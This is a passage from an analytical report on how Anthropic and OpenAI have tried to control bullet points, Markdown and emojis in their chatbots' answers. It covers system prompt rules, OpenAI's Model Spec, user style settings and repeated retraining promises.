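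> Inspectors found cracks. Repairs late, budget gone after the flood. Result: bridge closed.

It has no bullets and would be scored as fully compliant if we only counted Markdown. But the reader still has to work out how the events are connected, just as with four bullets.

Breunig partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. This could be right about Fable 5, whose prompt contained that rule. It's a poor explanation for Opus 5, because Anthropic had allowed lists wherever they helped clarity since the July 24 prompt. Breunig may have been using Opus 5 in a product with different instructions, but if it wrote this way in the ordinary app, its training was probably the cause.

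Anthropic's later changes fit that explanation. By October 30, its system prompt for Opus 5 asked for plain writing, with "short, direct sentences over compressed or clever phrasing", but the sentence about lists was unchanged. Anthropic also told Claude to avoid asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" constructions and stock phrases such as "worth noting". It would have had less reason to add an instruction against dense prose if permission to use lists had fixed the problem.

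### What Anthropic advises other developers

Developers who use Claude in their own products write their own system prompts. Anthropic's guide for them, *Prompting best practices*, recommends describing the format they want instead of the one they don't want. To reduce Markdown, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs".

The lists that o3-mini wrote with "•" characters show how a purely negative instruction can go wrong. "No Markdown" rules out only a notation, so a model can follow it and still use many layouts that nobody wanted. A request for paragraphs is harder to satisfy with a list.

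Anthropic also recommends writing the prompt in the same style as the desired output, so a developer who wants prose should write the instructions in prose. Removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce the amount in the answers. Anthropic's earlier *Claude 4 best practices* contained the same advice almost word for word. Neither guide includes measurements of how well it works.

Anthropic also recommends giving the model reasons for formatting rules. For a product that reads answers aloud, it says "NEVER use ellipses" is less effective than explaining that a text-to-speech engine won't be able to pronounce them, because Claude can generalize from the explanation. A model told that its answer will be read aloud could infer that it should avoid tables and asterisks too. The Fable 5.1 rule for emotional chats gives a reason, but most of the earlier rules for Anthropic's own apps did not.

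For developers who want more control, Anthropic offers a long sample instruction that calls for complete paragraphs in reports and technical explanations, allows simple headings and code blocks, and discourages bold and italics. It limits lists to "truly discrete items" or users who request them. The sample contains several negative commands, two of them partly in capitals ("DO NOT" and "NEVER"), so the company doesn't strictly follow its own advice to say what to write rather than what to avoid.

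The sample also tells Claude that prose "will improve user satisfaction". Anthropic cites no evidence for this, and the votes for bold text described earlier are some reason to doubt it.

Developers don't always want less formatting. OpenAI's sample instruction for GPT-5.2 specified compact bullets and short sections, nearly the reverse of Anthropic's sample. A support team that scans hundreds of answers a day might reasonably choose OpenAI's version, while a publisher might prefer Anthropic's.

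An old instruction can become harmful when the model changes. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so the long sample can remove structure that an answer needs. Developers can avoid this by deleting it or using a shorter rule. An instruction that reduces lists from 65% of answers to 4% is useful if about 4% of answers need a list. If the new model already writes lists in 20% of its answers, and nearly all of them are useful, the same reduction in odds would leave lists in about 0.5% of answers.

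Anthropic had already recommended shorter instructions for Fable 5. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the company reported that the model could write heavily structured descriptions of code changes without guidance, and that a brief request for brevity worked as well as naming each unwanted pattern. Shorter prompts are probably easier to maintain, but asking for brevity also shortens the content, so it's unclear how much formatting would have remained at the same length.

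### A repair for training or a choice about the product

A rule against bullets may mean that training had produced too many of them. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares such rules to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something foolish. On this reading, a system prompt largely records what the model did before its developer added the rules.

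Anthropic has used system prompts to correct trained models' behavior in areas other than formatting. It acknowledged that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that child safety also needed some improvement. It said that updates to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with these issues.

Instructions added to a system prompt as a temporary fix should disappear once training makes them unnecessary. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found this pattern with instructions for trick questions, such as how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". Anthropic included them in the prompt for Claude 3.7 and removed them for Claude 4, which answered the strawberry question correctly without them.

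Restrictions on lists lasted much longer. They appear in prompts for several generations of Claude, from November 2024 to June 2026. Either each generation still wrote too many lists, or Anthropic preferred paragraphs as a house style, just as a newspaper might have reporters spell out numbers below ten.

Some details favor the repair explanation. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly used plain lists, with little bold text and few headings. Anthropic's first restriction, for a version of the same model, banned lists but not bold text or headings, as one would expect if the company was responding to the model's actual output. Anthropic also loosened the rules around the time it reported a model that used less formatting by default.

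Other rules look more like product choices. Anthropic's stated reasons for avoiding bullets in refusals and emotional chats concern how the user will feel, so these rules make sense even for a model that formats very little. The company kept both rules for Fable 5.1 after relaxing the general restriction.

But those two rules are missing from the Opus 5 prompts published before and after Fable 5.1's release. If Anthropic wanted all Claude models to follow them, it would probably have included them in both models' prompts, unless Opus 5 already behaved that way. The difference suggests that Anthropic adjusts each prompt to that model's habits, even when the goal is a matter of taste.

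The repair explanation is therefore more convincing for the broad bans on lists, and the product explanation for the rules about tone. Anthropic didn't use these prompts to push Claude toward heavier formatting, except possibly in the October 2024 instructions. It could still have rewarded lists during training, or chosen example answers that contained them, even though it spent much of the next two years asking the finished models to write fewer.

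## OpenAI's Model Spec, user settings and retraining

While Anthropic was using system prompts to ask Claude for fewer lists, OpenAI tried to manage ChatGPT's formatting by writing a public policy on how its models should behave, giving users controls for emojis and lists, and retraining its models. OpenAI promised less formatting for everyone only with the retraining, and it has had to make that promise more than once.

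### Markdown in the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's policy for its models in both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI publishes it and uses it in training. The first version, from May 2024, made Markdown the default through a setting called "interactive", which was still in development. Unless OpenAI or a developer turned this setting off, the model would use "markdown formatting and a chatty style with clarifying questions".

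This is direct written evidence that OpenAI wanted its models to use Markdown. It is weaker evidence that the policy caused them to use it, because OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the document partly reflected guidance the company was already using. The default also didn't specify how much Markdown to use, so an answer could comply with one bold phrase or twelve headings.

OpenAI has published eight versions of the Spec. These four show how its treatment of formatting changed:

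| Version | Guidance on formatting |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | Markdown and a chatty style by default, with a planned switch to turn them off |
| February 12, 2025 | A section called "Use appropriate style", with defaults for formatting and delivery |
| August 18, 2026 | The same section, including an item on using Markdown and one on keeping speech brief and conversational |
| October 29, 2026 | No such section, and style depends on what users prefer |

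OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which summarizes the 2025 style section, gives "neat bullet points" as its first example of good delivery. The stated goal was clarity and usability, which could justify either adding a list or removing one.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the last two versions of the Model Spec. In the newer one, OpenAI deliberately leaves style, personality and many details of interaction to users' preferences. Markdown probably wasn't the main reason for this change, since the old section also contained principles such as "love humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that OpenAI was wrong to treat these as matters of style. The company may have changed its mind about Markdown, or it may have dropped the Markdown rule along with the text around it.

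### Who can override a default

OpenAI gives each principle in the Spec a level of authority, which determines who can change it:

| Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody during a conversation |
| System | OpenAI only |
| Developer | Developers |
| User | Developers and users, if they say so explicitly |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication |

The February 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of a user overriding a guideline by implication. The model avoids swearing by default, but it can swear if a user asks it to speak like a realistic pirate, because a realistic pirate would swear. If the rule against swearing were a User-level rule instead of a guideline, the model couldn't swear until the user explicitly allowed it.

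Context would override a guideline to use Markdown just as easily. A request for a text message to send to a friend implies leaving out headings, even if the user doesn't say so, because people don't put headings in text messages.

OpenAI explains the need for defaults with the example of a request for code that gives no guidance on style. The model has to choose a style without knowing whether the person wants code to paste straight into a file or an explanation of every step.

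Since October 2026, the model is supposed to rely more on what it knows about each user and carry preferences over from earlier conversations, so that people don't have to repeat themselves. But it shouldn't turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026). For example, a request for a table of phone plans doesn't justify using a table to answer a later question about a sick parent. An inferred preference also can't override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If a developer has asked for plain text, the model shouldn't use bullets just because the user seems to like them.

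In one of the new examples, a user who once asked not to be allowed to order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait. Asking is sensible for impulse purchases but would be tiresome for formatting. Few people want to answer a question about bullets before they get a recipe, so the model will usually have to guess.

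Those guesses could keep an unwanted habit going. A user who gets ten answers with lists and never complains may like lists, or may not have thought to object. A model that took silence for approval would keep writing lists either way. OpenAI tells the model to distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred, which should help if the model follows the rule.

Assistants that leave style to user preferences still need a default, because a new user has no history. The formatting of the first answer still depends on training and the system prompt, but outsiders no longer have a published Markdown rule to compare it with.

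Even a clear rule in the Spec doesn't guarantee the behavior. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. That figure isn't specific to formatting. The study also used each developer's own models as judges, and a judge biased toward bold text might easily approve an overformatted answer.

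*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI introduced in March 2026 to measure how well models follow its Spec. The Spec still covered style at that time, along with honesty, safety and many other topics. A model could score well overall and still write too many lists, so a useful test of formatting would need a separate score.

### The controls for emojis, headings and lists

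On December 19, 2025, OpenAI announced four controls in ChatGPT's personalization menu, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists to more, less or default.

According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses headers, lists and tables "when it helps" at the higher setting for headings and lists, and relies more on paragraphs at the lower one. The lower emoji setting keeps emojis out of informational answers but still allows a few in chatty ones, so people who want none would have to add their own instruction.

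OpenAI illustrates the settings with answers to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The version with more Markdown is a checklist of five labelled bullets, such as "Logistics: outfit, route, time, materials". The version with less Markdown is three sentences long and starts by advising the user to research the company "so you can speak specifically about why the role fits".

The two versions differ in content as well as layout. The checklist has more details to tick off, while the paragraph gives a reason for the research. The paragraph is also longer, at 39 words to the checklist's 30, so asking for less Markdown doesn't always produce a shorter answer. OpenAI may have written both examples by hand, but they show the same trade-off as the closed-bridge example at the start of this report.

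The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the settings probably work as an extension of custom instructions, directions a user writes once for all chats. If so, the settings have the same limits as a system prompt.

OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style. When the controls came out, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* found it unclear how much difference they would make. There still seems to be no published test of whether ChatGPT follows them. A few dozen answers under each setting would be enough to detect a large effect.

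The settings are also relative to a default that OpenAI keeps changing. In January 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default personality more conversational, and reminded users that they could still adjust its emoji use. Someone who chose "less" in December could therefore get different answers in February without changing the setting.

Even effective controls can't reduce formatting inflation much if few people use them. Suppose that 60% of answers contain a list, and that a tenth of users choose "less" and see lists in only 10% of their answers. If everyone asks equally many questions, the overall share falls only to 55%. Most people would notice no change unless OpenAI changed the default.

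### GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI changes the default mainly by releasing new versions of the model. In the first half of 2026 it repeatedly promised improvements in the style of Instant, the model that most people use in ChatGPT:

| Date | Model | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured tone, with the most important information first |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
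| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "If you want…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less verbosity and overformatting, and no gratuitous emojis |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

Press coverage of the May 5 release often included two figures, 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines, which come from a single pair of answers. In the Malay edition of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), both figures are in a caption comparing the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant on one prompt, "how do i tell my coworker to quit yapping all the time". eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model* presents them as a general property of the model.

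The announcement includes both answers in full, so anyone can count what changed:

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Words | about 260 | about 165 |
| Numbered suggestions | 5 | 0 |
| Bullets | 3 | 8 |
| Emojis | 1 | 0 |

By this count the new answer is about 36% shorter, somewhat more than OpenAI's figure, so the company may have counted differently. The newer model also dropped the emoji and a closing section headed "What not to do". But the number of list items stayed at eight. The older model gave five numbered suggestions and three bullets, and the newer one gave eight bullets. Because the new answer is shorter, it has at least 40% more list items for its length.

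OpenAI's caption describes the older answer as having more structure and polish than a casual question probably needed. That seems right, since the older answer gives each suggestion its own title and a comment on why it works. The new answer is easier to read, but it still uses a bulleted list when the user only needs one sentence to say to a colleague.

The announcement has two other pairs of answers. When the user asks for a new tea shop to try, the older model gives seven bullets and the newer one gives four, each alone under its own introductory line. The older model uses an emoji in a reply about algebra, while the newer one uses none in any of the three examples. OpenAI chose the prompts, so the examples show what it wanted readers to notice and can't establish how the models format answers on average.

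OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in an internal evaluation on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law. It gave no comparable figure to support its claims about headings, lists or emojis.

Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* found the new answers consistently tighter. It also treated the 30% figure more carefully, attributing it to "certain scenarios". The article supports the claim that answers got shorter, but one journalist's informal test provides little evidence about how often they contained lists.

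### The updates after May 5

Twenty-three days after the release, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". It said the model was now easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation and better paced when giving practical help. The announcement has no figures or examples, so we can't tell how many bullets the coworker answer would now have.

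OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have no entry for June. The company added a note to the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement on June 9, but only to say that it was extending the improved personalization to users of ChatGPT's free and Go plans. This could affect formatting indirectly if the model picks up a preference for paragraphs from someone's past chats, but OpenAI didn't present it as a change in style. The July entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for complex work, doesn't mention formatting either.

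OpenAI's developer guides are more informative about the GPT-6 models. In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown, and in November that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested developers revisit prompts that ask for concise answers, much as Anthropic warned about old formatting instructions for Claude.

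### Why OpenAI keeps making the same promise

OpenAI promised fewer emojis and less Markdown from GPT-4o in March 2025, and it was still promising less formatting in May 2026. This may be because each new model goes through preference training again. A fix to GPT-4o doesn't automatically carry over to a later model, and raters who still like lists could bring them back. The planted-preference experiment shows that this can happen quickly.

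Another possible explanation is that earlier fixes were partial. If 60% of answers contained a list and each update cut that share by a fifth, it would fall to 48% after one update and about 38% after two. OpenAI could truthfully promise fewer lists both times, and more than a third of answers would still contain one.

Researchers would need the actual share for each version to tell a slow decline from repeated relapses. The announcements would look the same if the first update cut the share to 48%, the next model returned it to 60%, and another update cut it to 48% again.

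The two promises of May 2026 are the best evidence that OpenAI's fixes were only partial. Both concern GPT-5.5 Instant, so a new model can't explain why OpenAI had to repeat itself within a month. The answers printed on May 5 had as many list items as before, which also suggests that the first attempt left much of the problem unfixed.

There is a similar hint in a phrase unrelated to Markdown. In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "If you want…". Yet the GPT-5.3 answer about the coworker, which OpenAI published in May, ends with an offer that begins "If you want, tell me what your coworker is like". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI promised only to reduce the phrase and may have saved the answer before the March update.

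The main evidence for relapses into heavy formatting is GPT-6 Astra's tendency to use lists and tables, which OpenAI described four months after promising less formatting from GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI was describing Astra in the API, and Astra isn't Instant's successor. OpenAI may also have wanted the extra structure, since it recommended the style as easy to scan.

Users could keep complaining even if training worked perfectly, because their tastes differ. If half of users want lists in a third of their answers and the other half want them in two thirds, a default of one half is wrong for everyone, and raising or lowering it would make one group unhappier. OpenAI evidently expects such differences, because its menu lets users choose more or fewer lists. If it published how many people choose each, outsiders could see whether users are evenly divided or mostly want fewer lists.

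An even split would not easily explain the direction of OpenAI's announcements, though. From March 2025 to August 2026, whenever OpenAI mentioned bullets, Markdown or emojis in default answers in its release notes, it promised less of them. This suggests that the models were formatting more than OpenAI thought most users wanted. It could also mean that people who dislike bullets complain more than people who like them.

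The evidence can therefore rule out the idea that OpenAI fixes the problem completely and only a new model brings it back. It can't show how much of the remaining formatting comes from incomplete fixes, renewed preference training or differences in taste. Paying users kept access to GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after its replacement arrived, so outsiders could have compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant before and after the May 28 update. OpenAI could still make this comparison with its stored models, and could include the version of each model from just before preference training.
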